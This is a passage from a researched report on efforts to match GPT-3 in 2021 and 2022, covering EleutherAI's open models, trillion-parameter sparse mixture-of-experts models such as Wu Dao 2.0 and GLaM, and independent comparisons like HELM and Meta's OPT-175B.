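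Connor Leahy, one of EleutherAI's founders, had earlier tried to replicate GPT-2 on TPUs, Google's AI chips, which Google lent to researchers for free. EleutherAI started with the same chips, but expected to need at least two years to train a GPT-3-size model on them, according to VentureBeat. In January 2021, EleutherAI announced that CoreWeave, a cloud company that also mined cryptocurrency, would provide enough GPUs for a model on GPT-3's scale. In return, EleutherAI would publicly thank the company, make a compressed version that was cheaper to run, and publish the weights. Leahy thought the full model might be ready by August 2021, according to The Batch's *Language Models Want to Be Free*.

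While the group waited for the GPUs, it trained two models on Google's chips and called them GPT-Neo. They have 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, the same sizes as two of the smaller models in the GPT-3 paper. In a history of its first year, EleutherAI (2021) recalled that members saw them as proofs of concept and left them in storage for months. The group released them on 21 March 2021, not expecting much interest in such small models. By July people had downloaded them more than 100,000 times.

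GPT-J followed in June 2021, with 6 billion parameters. Its developers had written new training software, which InfoQ (2021) described as 125% more efficient than the software used for the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. According to EleutherAI's model card, GPT-J trained on 402 billion tokens using a TPU v3-256, part of a large Google cluster. That is a third more tokens than OpenAI used to train any version of GPT-3.

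### Training GPT-NeoX-20B

CoreWeave's cluster was not ready until the autumn of 2021, after a worldwide chip shortage. It had 12 servers with eight NVIDIA A100s each, 96 chips in all, compared with the thousands that Microsoft, NVIDIA and Huawei used.

The model largely follows GPT-3, as Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, explain. It has 44 layers and a width of 6,144. They couldn't afford to try out different training settings at full size, so they took the batch size from OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model and chose a learning rate between those of the 13- and 175-billion ones. The main changes to the design came from GPT-J:

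- GPT-NeoX-20B handles word order with rotary embeddings. These rotate some of the numbers that attention compares, by an angle that grows with the token's position. When attention compares two tokens, only the difference between their angles matters, so the model responds to the distance between tokens, as Gopher does.
- Each layer runs attention and its second operation side by side instead of one after the other. This reduces the communication between chips, and had made GPT-J's software about 15% faster.

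The group also built a new tokenizer with single tokens for runs of up to 24 spaces, which shortens computer code.

The volunteers wanted to keep every saved copy of the model from the training run but hadn't set aside enough storage. They had to move files by hand, and the run crashed when they forgot. They had also mistakenly given each layer two separate normalisation steps instead of a shared one. They noticed too late to start again, though small experiments suggested that the mistake made no difference.

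EleutherAI's own sources disagree about how much text the model saw. A later history by EleutherAI puts it at 400 billion tokens. Black and colleagues give 150,000 steps of about 3.15 million tokens, which comes to 472 billion. They also report that training took 1,830 hours, at 117 trillion operations a second per chip. In that time the 96 chips would have done

96 × 117 × 10¹² × 1,830 × 3,600 ≈ 7.4 × 10²² operations

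The training software repeated part of the calculation to save memory, so the right divisor is 8 times the number of parameters, as with Yuan 1.0. That gives about 460 billion tokens, so the paper's figure is probably right and the 400 billion figure is probably a loose recollection.

Training GPT-NeoX-20B on 472 billion tokens took 5.7 × 10²² FLOP by the usual formula, or 18% of GPT-3's training compute. Excluding repeated computation, each chip performed about 90 trillion operations a second. EleutherAI's volunteers had built their code on public software from Microsoft and NVIDIA. Those companies got a similar 84 to 93 trillion from the same type of chip, on a far larger cluster.

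EleutherAI (2022) announced GPT-NeoX-20B at the start of February 2022 and put the weights online on 9 February, under a licence that lets anyone use and change them, including for profit.

### Scores against GPT-3

Black and colleagues tested their models and OpenAI's with the same software, paying for access to GPT-3 through the API. Like AI21, they took Davinci to be the full GPT-3. They took Curie to be the 6.7-billion-parameter version, which makes it the natural comparison for GPT-J. The closest GPT-3 to GPT-NeoX-20B in size was the 13-billion-parameter version, but none of the API models seemed to be that size. The table gives percentages of correct answers without worked examples:

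| Test | GPT-J (6B) | GPT-3 Curie (6.7B) | GPT-NeoX (20B) | GPT-3 Davinci (175B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 68.3 | 69.3 | 72.0 | 75.2 |
| Plausible continuations (HellaSwag) | 51.8 | 50.5 | 53.5 | 59.2 |
| Ambiguous words (Winogrande) | 64.0 | 64.9 | 66.1 | 69.9 |
| Physical know-how (PIQA) | 75.2 | 76.7 | 77.9 | 79.1 |
| School science, easier (ARC-Easy) | 67.0 | 68.2 | 72.3 | 76.2 |
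| School science, harder (ARC-Challenge) | 34.0 | 33.4 | 38.0 | 43.5 |
| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 17.0 | 19.6 | 25.9 | 40.9 |
| Two-digit addition | 23.8 | 2.5 | 57.0 | 76.9 |
| Two-digit subtraction | 21.6 | 7.6 | 68.0 | 58.0 |

(Davinci's HellaSwag score is 20 points lower here than in AI21's test of the same model, probably because the two groups scored answers differently. These numbers are only good for comparisons within the table.)

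GPT-J performed about as well as Curie, then OpenAI's second-best commercial model. It scored within three points of Curie on 15 of the 16 language tests with results for both, though usually slightly lower. The exception was a small test of ambiguous pronouns, where it trailed by 18 points. The public could therefore download a model of roughly Curie's quality about a year after the GPT-3 paper.

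GPT-NeoX-20B beat Curie on all nine tests in the table, but on the first seven it closed only a quarter to a half of the gap between Curie and Davinci. It was furthest behind on trivia. It beat the full GPT-3 at subtraction, however, which Black and colleagues attributed to the many equations in the Pile, EleutherAI's training dataset. They warned against taking this as evidence that the model understood arithmetic better, since other researchers had found that GPT-J did best on the sums that appeared most often in that dataset.

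A 13-billion-parameter model from Meta's FairSeq project, also free to download, was closer in size to GPT-NeoX-20B. EleutherAI first announced that GPT-NeoX-20B had done worse than the FairSeq model on standard language tests, but later attributed the result to a bug in the code that merged GPT-NeoX-20B's files. In the paper, GPT-NeoX-20B scores higher on 22 of 32 tests and lower on four. Its developers could not explain why it is still clearly behind on HellaSwag.

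Black and colleagues also call their model a "powerful few-shot learner" because its average score rose by 6.0 points when the prompt included five examples, while the FairSeq model's rose by 1.8. On the 15 language tests for which the paper gives GPT-NeoX-20B's scores with and without examples, the average rose by only about 0.2 points, so nearly all of the improvement came from mathematics and exam questions. The researchers couldn't afford to run the five-example tests on GPT-3.

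### Enough training text, by accident

Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG had about one training token per parameter or fewer. EleutherAI's models had far more:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (billions) | Tokens per parameter | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 6 | 402 | 67 | 1.4 × 10²² |
| GPT-3, 6.7-billion version | 6.7 | 300 | 45 | 1.2 × 10²² |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 | 472 | 24 | 5.7 × 10²² |
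| GPT-3, 13-billion version | 13 | 300 | 23 | 2.3 × 10²² |
| GPT-3, full size | 175 | 300 | 1.7 | 3.1 × 10²³ |

Hoffmann and colleagues' results at DeepMind imply that training on about 20 tokens per parameter is compute-optimal. By that standard, neither GPT-J nor GPT-NeoX-20B was undertrained, and GPT-J was trained on well over the optimal number of tokens for its size. A model of about 11 billion parameters trained on 220 billion tokens would have made slightly better use of GPT-J's training compute, although a smaller model is cheaper to run.

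EleutherAI had meant to stop training GPT-NeoX-20B after one pass through the Pile, at around 300 billion tokens, but continued into a second pass because the loss was still falling. DeepMind published its results two months after the run ended, and EleutherAI then described its model as compute-optimal "completely by happenstance". Even the original plan would have given 15 tokens per parameter. OpenAI's smaller models had ratios similar to EleutherAI's, as the table shows. Developers in these years tended to use a few hundred billion tokens regardless of model size, which was plenty for 20 billion parameters but far too little for 175 billion.

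### What people could do with the weights

With the weights, researchers could look at the numbers inside a model as it ran, change them, or train the model further, instead of only testing it from the outside. Black and colleagues list several studies that depended on earlier open models, including studies of how models memorise their training text and where they store facts. To support research on how a model changes as it learns, they also saved a copy of GPT-NeoX-20B every 1,000 training steps and offered the copies on request. Almost a year later, EleutherAI had received no serious requests for them.

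Running GPT-NeoX-20B took two high-end gaming graphics cards or one professional card, which a university laboratory could buy. Few laboratories could have run a model of GPT-3's size even if OpenAI had released it, so for many researchers a 20-billion-parameter model was more useful than a true replica. Stella Biderman, one of the paper's lead authors, told the US Senate that EleutherAI had released three models that were each the largest open one in the world at the time. This leaves out an 11-billion-parameter model from 2020 or earlier, which performed badly and whose published code didn't work. EleutherAI says on its website that people have downloaded its models more than 100 million times.

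### Why it stopped at 20 billion

In their own accounts, the members mostly blame a lack of chips and time. By July 2021 they had code they believed could train a 175-billion-parameter model, and were waiting for hardware. They then got 96 chips, which at the speed of the GPT-NeoX-20B run would have needed about 14 months to match the computation used to train GPT-3, finishing around the start of 2023. Memory would also have been a problem. At the 20 bytes per parameter that Smith and colleagues counted for Megatron-Turing NLG, a model of GPT-3's size needs 3.5 terabytes. The whole cluster had 3.84 terabytes, which leaves very little for intermediate results.

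This rules out 175 billion parameters, but it doesn't explain why the group chose 20 billion. In the 76 days that the run lasted, the same chips could have trained a model of about 31 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. EleutherAI probably chose the smaller size to meet its schedule. It had hoped to release the model at the end of 2021, on the first anniversary of the Pile, and the run began around early November. Training a 20-billion-parameter model on the planned 300 billion tokens would have taken about 48 days, just short enough to finish by then.

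Volunteer labour was also running short. Phang and colleagues write that participants lost interest in projects and delivered work late or not at all. Leahy found that people would not do boring jobs, such as fixing bugs, without pay, and that this got worse once the pandemic eased and they had other things to do. In March 2022 Leahy launched Conjecture, an AI safety company. Ben Wang, who had led the work on GPT-J's software, and Leo Gao, another early member, went to OpenAI.

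One participant later recalled a different reason on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. The group, they wrote, had been reluctant to speed up a race to build more powerful AI. Some members did worry about this. Leahy has said that EleutherAI was the first to find at least two ways of making models more capable, and that it kept them private for a time. One was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Leahy has also said that releasing GPT-J may have been a mistake, though he doubted it.

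EleutherAI's 2021 blog post *Why Release a Large Language Model* attributed more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 to the GPT-3 paper, which had shown that such a model was possible and fairly simple to build. The group said it would hold back a truly unprecedented model, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, nearly 6,000 times GPT-3's size. In 2022 Black and colleagues added that the companies pushing hardest for more capable AI already had stronger models and would gain little from GPT-NeoX-20B. Both arguments would have applied equally well to an open model with 175 billion parameters, which EleutherAI had promised CoreWeave.

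Reluctance to contribute to a race is more believable as EleutherAI's reason for not starting a larger training run after February 2022, but even then there were simpler reasons. Much of the leadership had left, and by the end of the year other developers had released several larger models, including one as big as GPT-3. EleutherAI concluded that researchers no longer depended on it for access to such models and turned to studying how models work, which it said had been its aim all along.

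## Announcements and papers on sparse models: Wu Dao 2.0 and the trillion-parameter claims

EleutherAI's largest model had a ninth as many parameters as GPT-3. On 1 June 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) announced Wu Dao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. In October researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba described a design with 10 trillion. Both are sparse mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a small part of the model, so the totals are a poor guide to how much computation went into training. Researchers at Google and Meta found that the extra parameters did save computation, but much less than the totals suggest.

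### How a mixture-of-experts layer routes tokens

A mixture-of-experts layer keeps the attention step of an ordinary transformer layer but replaces the second operation, which transforms each token's list of numbers on its own, with many parallel versions of it, the "experts". Most designs do this in every other layer. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, a paper from Google, set out the steps:

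1. A small matrix, the router, multiplies the token's list x and produces one score hᵢ for each expert.
2. The layer turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1: pᵢ = exp(hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(hⱼ).
3. It selects the k experts with the highest probabilities. The Switch Transformer uses k = 1, and most of its rivals used k = 2.
4. Only the selected experts process the token. The layer adds up their outputs Eᵢ(x), each multiplied by its probability: y = Σ pᵢ Eᵢ(x).

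Multiplying by the probability allows the router to learn. If an expert's output helped predict the next token, training raises that expert's probability for similar tokens. Nobody assigns the experts subjects in advance.

The experts usually sit on different chips, and each can take a limited number of tokens. If a batch of 800 tokens were split evenly among a layer's four experts, each would get 200. Developers add some slack, say 25%, so each expert can take 250. If the router sends 300 tokens to one expert, the last 50 skip the layer and pass unchanged to the next one. Fedus and colleagues found that this typically happened to fewer than 1% of tokens.

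It would happen far more often if the router sent everything to a few favourites, so training adds a penalty for imbalance:

penalty = 0.01 × N × Σ fᵢ Pᵢ

N is the number of experts, fᵢ the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ the average probability the router gives that expert. With four experts and an even split, the penalty is 0.01 × 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 0.01. If the router sends every token to one expert with probability 1, the penalty is four times as large.

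A developer can therefore keep adding experts to increase the total number of parameters. The arithmetic per token hardly changes, because each token still passes through only one or two experts.

### GLaM: 1.2 trillion parameters, 97 billion at a time

*GLaM* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes a sparse language model from Google in enough detail to calculate its parameter counts. The model has 64 layers, half of which contain 64 experts each. An expert consists mainly of two matrices of 8,192 × 32,768 numbers, which together hold 537 million parameters. Each token uses two experts in each of those layers.

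| Part of GLaM | Parameters stored (billions) | Parameters used per token (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 32 × 64 × 0.537 ≈ 1,100 | 32 × 2 × 0.537 ≈ 34 |
| Everything else | 62 | 62 |
| Total | 1,162 | 97 |

So GLaM has almost seven times as many parameters as GPT-3 but uses only about half as many on each token. The usual formula for training compute still works if N stands for the active parameters. Google trained GLaM on about 600 billion tokens, which gives

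6 × 96.6 × 10⁹ × 600 × 10⁹ ≈ 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP

or about 11% more than GPT-3. Putting the total number of parameters into the formula would give twelve times too much.

The ratio of total to active parameters also varies widely between sparse models. The largest Switch Transformer, Switch-C, has 1.57 trillion parameters, but Du and colleagues list it as using 1.5 billion per token, as many as GPT-2 had in total. GLaM, also a "trillion-parameter model", does more than sixty times as much computation per token as Switch-C.

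### What BAAI announced

BAAI dates from 2018, and China's Ministry of Science and Technology and the Beijing city government provided much of its funding. It released the first version of Wu Dao in March 2021, according to *Beijing AI academy unveils world's largest pre-trained deep learning model* (Global Times, 2021). Jie Tang, a professor at Tsinghua University, led the work. Less than three months later, BAAI presented version 2.0 at its annual conference as the largest model in the world. *全球最大智能模型“悟道2.0”在京发布* (华, 2021), a report in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, stressed that the model had exceeded the Switch Transformer's record of 1.6 trillion parameters.

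The fullest account in English is Du's (2021) article for the news site PingWest, *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI with a model of 1.75 trillion*. At the conference, BAAI showed Wu Dao 2.0 writing essays and classical poems, answering questions, captioning pictures and generating pictures from descriptions. The model also supplied the words for a "virtual idol", an animated character with a synthetic voice. BAAI did not open the model to the public that day, but planned to offer access through APIs the following year.

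BAAI gave test results only for "sub-models", and the main results concerned images. It said that one or more of these sub-models had beaten OpenAI's CLIP and Google's ALIGN at matching English captions to photographs, and that another, CogView, had beaten OpenAI's DALL-E at generating images. Neither result is evidence of whether Wu Dao 2.0 could do what GPT-3 did. It is also unclear how the sub-models related to the 1.75 trillion parameters, or whether a single network contained them all.

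Wu Dao 2.0's hardware is less well documented than its software. Du of PingWest reported that BAAI had used Chinese supercomputing clusters, with help from members who had worked on the country's national supercomputers.

### FastMoE

Before 2021, the only system that could train very large mixture-of-experts models depended on Google's own chips and software. Researchers at Tsinghua, BAAI and the start-up Recurrent AI wrote one that runs on ordinary GPUs and PyTorch, the most popular programming framework among AI researchers. *FastMoE* (He, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) described the system in March, and BAAI made the code public. With two lines of code, users can convert a model in NVIDIA's Megatron-LM into a mixture of experts.

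FastMoE mainly solves a sorting problem. GPUs are fast when they multiply large blocks of numbers, but a router scatters the tokens of a batch among many experts. Processing tokens one by one used less than 5% of a GPU's peak speed. FastMoE gathers all the tokens bound for the same expert into one block, runs the experts in parallel, and puts the results back in their original order. When the experts are on different machines, the machines first exchange token counts so that each can set aside enough memory, and then exchange the tokens.

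That exchange takes a lot of time. Jiaao He and colleagues tested FastMoE on eight servers with one NVIDIA V100 each. Going from one GPU to two halved the total speed, because the network was too slow. Eight GPUs managed 25 trillion operations a second, which by the same figures is only about a quarter more than one GPU. The researchers also trained a GPT-style model with 96 experts per layer, but it was far smaller than a model with 1.75 trillion parameters. In January 2022, *DeepSpeed-MoE*, a Microsoft paper that compares several such systems, noted that no results from large-scale training with FastMoE were available yet.

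FastMoE is therefore evidence that BAAI had a workable way to build a very large sparse model, but not that the model performed well.

### What is missing on Wu Dao 2.0

BAAI does not appear to have published a paper on the 1.75-trillion-parameter model. The number of experts and active parameters, the amount of training text, the length of the training run and the model's scores on GPT-3's tests all remain unknown.

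Wu Dao 2.0's compute is impossible to estimate even roughly without its number of active parameters. It had about 1.7 billion active if it used the same share of its parameters per token as Switch-C, and about 145 billion if it used the same share as GLaM. For the same training text, the higher figure would mean nearly ninety times as much compute. PanGu-α's missing token count made its compute uncertain by a factor of only about eight, and that was enough to change the conclusion about it.

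Many reports still took the parameter total at face value. VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* said Wu Dao 2.0 could write text that people couldn't tell from human prose, and listed it with HyperCLOVA as an example of "model diffusion", Jack Clark's term for the spread of GPT-3-style models to other companies and states. Tsinghua University's *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI* called it the world's largest language model. OpenAI and Inspur had both tested whether people could tell their models' writing from human writing, but no such test of Wu Dao 2.0 is publicly known.

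The Tsinghua group's next large language model is much easier to judge, because the group published the kind of evidence that BAAI never gave for Wu Dao 2.0. GLM-130B, released in 2022, is a dense model in Chinese and English with 130 billion parameters, a thirteenth as many as Wu Dao 2.0. It was trained on 400 billion tokens, which comes to 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, almost exactly GPT-3's compute. Tsinghua KEG's *GLM-130B* reports that the model beat GPT-3 by 5.0% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, and by 0.9% on the MMLU exams.

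### Switch Transformer and M6 against dense models

Google had tested its own trillion-parameter model much more carefully, though not against GPT-3. Fedus and colleagues compared the Switch Transformers with Google's T5 models, which learn by filling in missing words and on which the Switch Transformers are based. In the cleanest comparison, they added 64 experts to a small T5 model while keeping the arithmetic per token the same. The sparse version reached the same loss as the dense one in a seventh of the time.

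At full size the advantage was smaller. Switch-C reached a given loss in a quarter of the time that the 11-billion-parameter T5 took, even though it used only about a fourteenth of the operations. Its loss after 250,000 training steps was about the same as T5's after 500,000, and each step took a seventh of the arithmetic. Moving tokens between chips presumably took up much of the extra time.

A lower loss also didn't reliably mean better results after fine-tuning. Google trained a second large model, Switch-XXL, with only 395 billion parameters but about seven times as much arithmetic per token as Switch-C. The two had similar losses, but on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, Switch-XXL got 89.6% of answers exactly right and Switch-C got 87.7%. Switch-XXL beat the dense T5 on trivia (47.5% to 42.9%) but fell short of it on the SuperGLUE language tasks (87.5 to 89.3). It was trained on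 about half as much text as T5. Its training was sometimes unstable, and Google stopped it early.

Alibaba's evidence for its M6 models, which handle Chinese text and images, is more limited. *M6* (2021), from March, compares a dense version with 10 billion parameters and a sparse one with 100 billion, which Alibaba trained on 128 NVIDIA A100s. The sparse model reached a loss of 2.297 in perhaps half the time the dense one took to reach a slightly better 2.253.

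Alibaba then raised the total parameter count. *M6-T* (2021) describes a version with a trillion parameters and 960 experts, which represents each token with only 1,024 numbers, a twelfth as many as GPT-3 uses. *M6-10T* (2021) increases the number of experts to 10,240 per layer and the total to 10 trillion parameters. Alibaba fitted them in by keeping some in ordinary computer memory rather than on the GPUs. The paper presents the model as a demonstration of how to train at an extreme size, and the 10 trillion figure is most fairly read that way.

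### Meta's matched comparison

The best evidence on what the extra parameters are worth comes from Meta. Artetxe, Bhosale and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts*, trained dense models of GPT-3's design with up to 13 billion parameters, and sparse ones with 512 experts per layer and up to 1.1 trillion. All of them saw 300 billion tokens of the same text, and the researchers ran the same tests on all of them. The table gives average scores, with compute as a share of GPT-3's by Meta's own count:

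| Model | Training compute | Zero-shot, six tests (%) | Few-shot, three tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 6.7 billion | 4% | 72.2 | 69.3 |
| Sparse, 1.1 trillion | 5% | 75.0 | 70.1 |
| Dense, 13 billion | 8% | 74.2 | 71.8 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 100% | 76.9 | 76.9 |

With no examples in the prompt, the sparse model came within two points of GPT-3 using a twentieth of the compute. With examples, it fell almost seven points behind. The two columns cover different tests, but the pattern holds on the three they share, where the gap without examples was only 2.5 points. Few-shot prompting was GPT-3's main novelty, and on that measure the sparse model, with six times GPT-3's parameters, performed between dense models of 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

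The match with the 6.7-billion-parameter model isn't exact either, since the sparse model took 30% more compute. Artetxe and colleagues corrected for such differences by estimating how much compute dense and sparse models would each need to reach the same score. The sparse model needed about a quarter as much for small training runs, and about half as much at the largest size they could compare. The saving was greatest, eight- to sixteenfold, on text like the training text, and almost vanished on a collection of mathematics problems. If the saving kept shrinking with size, there might be little left at GPT-3's scale, but nobody had yet tested this with equal data.

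### GLaM against GPT-3

GLaM came closest. Du and colleagues took 29 of the tests in the GPT-3 paper, leaving out translation, arithmetic and word-scrambling:

| Average over 29 tests | GPT-3 | GLaM |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 56.9 | 62.7 |
| One-shot | 61.6 | 65.5 |
| Few-shot | 65.2 | 68.1 |

GLaM was especially strong on trivia. It scored 75.0% on TriviaQA with one example, while GPT-3 scored 71.2% with 64 examples. As with Meta's model, its lead over GPT-3 shrank with more examples. Some of the zero-shot lead is probably an artifact of formatting, since GPT-3's score of zero on the word-sense test WiC would by itself lower its average by nearly two points.

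Google emphasized that training GLaM took a third of the energy used for GPT-3, 456 megawatt-hours against 1,287. GLaM's training took slightly more compute than GPT-3's, so the reduction came from newer chips and better software, not sparsity. A fairer comparison uses an earlier checkpoint of GLaM, saved after 280 billion training tokens, which already scored about as well as GPT-3 or better. Training to that point had used 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, half of GPT-3's total, and a sixth of the energy.

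The experts account for only part of that saving of half. Google used its own training text, and a smaller GLaM scored lower when trained on unfiltered web pages instead of filtered ones. But Google also trained dense models on GLaM's text, and the sparse models beat dense ones that did similar amounts of arithmetic per token. On tests of language understanding, that lead grew with model size, whereas Meta had found that it shrank. The two labs used different numbers of experts and different text, and neither paper shows which of these differences matters.

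### Memory and transfer: the objections and what became of them

Running a sparse model requires storing every expert, including those the next token won't use. At two bytes per parameter, GLaM takes up 2.3 terabytes and needs at least 30 of NVIDIA's 80-gigabyte A100s, while GPT-3 would fit on five. A company with millions of users can keep all 30 busy because different users' tokens go to different experts. With few users, most of the chips sit idle, and Du and colleagues acknowledged that this makes a sparse model more expensive to serve. A university laboratory that could barely run GPT-NeoX-20B had no use for a trillion-parameter model, though Meta made its sparse models available to researchers.

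Fedus and colleagues tried to avoid this by distillation, training a small dense model to imitate a large sparse one. The small model had about a twentieth of the parameters and kept around 30% of the large model's improvement.

It was also unclear whether sparse models adapt well to new tasks. After fine-tuning, the score of Meta's 207-billion-parameter sparse model on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation, fell from 70.5% to 42.2%, while the comparable dense model's score rose from 58.4% to 74.1%. However, Meta had fine-tuned both kinds of model with the same method and suspected that sparse models needed a different one.

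That suspicion looks right in hindsight. Many leading open-weight models of 2025 and 2026 are sparse, and their developers routinely train them further after the main run. rednote-hilab's *dots.llm1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a Chinese social media company's model that has 142 billion parameters, 14 billion of them active. After further training, it performed about as well as Qwen2.5-72B, a dense model from Alibaba. It needs twice the memory of the dense model but a fifth of the arithmetic per token. The memory objection was correct, but developers with enough users now accept the extra memory use.

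Trillion-parameter models have come back. *Ling 2.0 and Ling-1T* reports that Ling-1T uses about 50 billion parameters per token. Shanghai Open's *Towards AI4S 2.0* reports that the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory released the weights of a trillion-parameter scientific model in February 2026. Ling-1T and dots.llm1 use 5 to 10% of their parameters on each token, close to GLaM's 8% and far above Switch-C's 0.1%. Their developers also publish the number of active parameters alongside the total, which BAAI did not do for Wu Dao 2.0.

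## Side-by-side tests: what counts as having caught up

A developer could catch up with GPT-3 by building a model with as many parameters, using as much training compute, scoring as well on the same tests, or giving customers something as useful. Models often met some of these standards but not others. PanGu-α had more parameters than GPT-3 but probably used about a sixth of its training compute. GPT-J had only 6 billion parameters but roughly matched Curie, OpenAI's second-best commercial model. Gopher beat GPT-3 in 55 of 57 exam subjects but was not available to customers.

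Rethink Priorities calls a model "GPT-3-like" if it is dense, predicts text from left to right and took at least 10²³ FLOP to train, which is only a third of GPT-3's compute. Its definition of a replication is stricter, requiring the same architecture as the original and scores within 2% of the original's on the same benchmarks.

Parameter count is the easiest of the four measures to check and the least informative. Test scores come closer to measuring ability, but only if both models are tested under the same conditions. Until late 2022, most published scores came from the models' own developers.

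### HELM: the same prompts for thirty models

The largest independent comparison came from Stanford University in November 2022. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, or HELM (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), tested 30 models from 12 organisations. Its 16 core tasks, all in English, include answering questions, ranking search results, summarising news and spotting toxic comments. Besides accuracy, it measures qualities such as bias, speed and how well a model handles typing errors.

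Before HELM, published scores for each model covered an average of only 17.9% of the core tasks, and some pairs of models had no test in common. HELM raised the average to 96%.

Each model got the same prompts, usually with five worked examples. OpenAI had drawn new examples for each question when it tested GPT-3, but HELM kept the same five throughout a task, as a user with only a few examples would have to. It then repeated the task with two other sets of examples to see how much the choice mattered. The tests used $38,001 worth of commercial API access and about 19,500 GPU hours. Microsoft and NVIDIA let Stanford test Megatron-Turing NLG, which was not public. Stanford had no access to Gopher, so all the evidence on that model comes from DeepMind.

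HELM ranks models by how often they beat another model on a task. A later OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, came first, winning more than 90% of its comparisons. Megatron-Turing NLG came second and a 52-billion-parameter model from the American company Anthropic third. The original GPT-3, which OpenAI sold as "davinci", was also in the top ten, as were OPT-175B from Meta and GLM-130B from Tsinghua. Jurassic-1 Jumbo and BLOOM, an open multilingual model, were at the bottom of the top ten, and GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B were outside it.

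A place in the top ten is less impressive than it sounds, because the field included models with well under a billion parameters. A difference of one place also means little. The accuracies on three of the tasks show how much the order changed from test to test:

| Model | Film reviews: positive or negative (%) | Assorted text classification (%) | Toxic comments (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | about 95 | 66.7 | 66.8 |
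| Megatron-Turing NLG | about 95 | under 80 | about 60 |
| GPT-3 (davinci) | – | 67.5 | 53 or less |
| OPT-175B | about 95 | under 80 | 50.2 |
| GLM-130B | 95.5 | 85.8 | 55 or less |
| BLOOM | about 95 | under 80 | about 61 |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | a few points lower | 78 to 80 | 55 or less |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 94.8 | under 80 | 55 or less |
| GPT-J | – | 78 to 80 | 55 or less |

The film review test was too easy to separate the models. On toxic comments, most of them scored little better than the 50% expected from guessing. On assorted classification, GPT-J beat GPT-3 by more than ten points with one twenty-ninth as many parameters. Someone could have argued that a small open model had overtaken GPT-3 by citing only that test.

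Questions about facts separated the largest models more clearly. Megatron-Turing NLG and Anthropic's model had similar accuracies on most tasks, but Megatron-Turing NLG answered 38.5% of Google users' questions correctly from memory, compared with 28.7% for Anthropic's model. That fits DeepMind's finding that making a model larger mainly helps with knowledge.

Jurassic-1 Jumbo tied with GPT-3 in AI21's own tests but ranked below it in HELM, where AI21's 17-billion-parameter model also beat Jumbo on film reviews and assorted classification. The tie came from ten zero-shot multiple-choice tests, so it may well hold for that kind of test but not for the wider range of tasks in HELM.

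### OPT-175B, a declared replication

Meta, the owner of Facebook, tried to replicate GPT-3 itself, while most rivals wanted a similar model. In *OPT*, published in May 2022, Zhang, Roller and colleagues set out to match GPT-3's size and performance and to share their models' weights with researchers. OPT-175B has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, the same as GPT-3.

Meta collected about 180 billion tokens of mostly English text from books, news, Reddit conversations and parts of the Pile. The training schedule covered 300 billion tokens, so the model must have gone through the text about 1.7 times. This schedule gives about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute, the same as GPT-3. Meta used 992 NVIDIA A100s, which at their best speed would have needed 25 days. In practice, the team dealt with hardware failures for two months, restarting training manually at least 35 times and taking more than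 100 machines out of service. The loss also rose sharply several times, and the team had to go back to an earlier copy of the model and continue with a lower learning rate. Meta published its logbook of the training run.

Zhang and colleagues tested OPT-175B on 16 language tasks with OpenAI's prompts. Without worked examples in the prompt, OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks and did worse on three. On the other three, both families' scores varied so erratically with model size that they are of little use for comparison. Over 14 benchmarks, OPT-175B averaged about two percentage points below GPT-3. Zhang and colleagues are inconsistent about the results for prompts with examples, describing the two models as similar in the text but OPT as lagging behind in a caption.

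OPT-175B seems to have reached parity with GPT-3 on short English tests. Rethink Priorities counts it as the first successful declared replication, though its two-point deficit is at the edge of their definition. Part of the deficit may come from the testing, because Meta compared its own measurements with OpenAI's published scores. On one reading test, Meta could not reproduce GPT-3's published score even by running GPT-3 through the API. OPT may also have been weaker at learning from examples in the prompt. HELM, which gave both models identical prompts, put both in its top ten and found OPT-175B the most accurate open model overall.

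The two models differed more in other ways. OPT-175B was better at recognising hate speech, with an F1 score of 81 against GPT-3's 67 when given worked examples and three possible answers. It was also more likely to produce toxic text. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the unmoderated Reddit conversations in its training data explain both. When given a direct instruction, OPT-175B tended to write a dialogue that began with the instruction instead of carrying it out. Zhang and colleagues thought the technology "premature for commercial deployment", and Meta offered the largest model only to researchers, under a non-commercial licence.

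### BLOOM and GLM-130B

BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters, followed in 2022. It came from BigScience, a research collaboration started by the AI company Hugging Face. French state agencies funded the computing. Anyone could download BLOOM, unlike OPT-175B.

Tsinghua KEG, the group that built GLM-130B, also compared its model with OPT-175B and BLOOM on LAMBADA, the last-word test. Going by its reported leads, OPT-175B scored 1.5 points below GPT-3 and BLOOM 8 points below. These are the developers' own measurements, but they match HELM's finding that OPT-175B was close to GPT-3 and BLOOM was not. Liang and colleagues attribute BLOOM's weak results to its multilingual training, since HELM tests only English.

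GLM-130B was the most accurate of the 30 models in HELM on film reviews and on a mix of classification tasks. Of the three open models in this class, it is the most likely to have passed GPT-3 in English, although its lead on harder exams is tiny.

### MMLU scores from different laboratories

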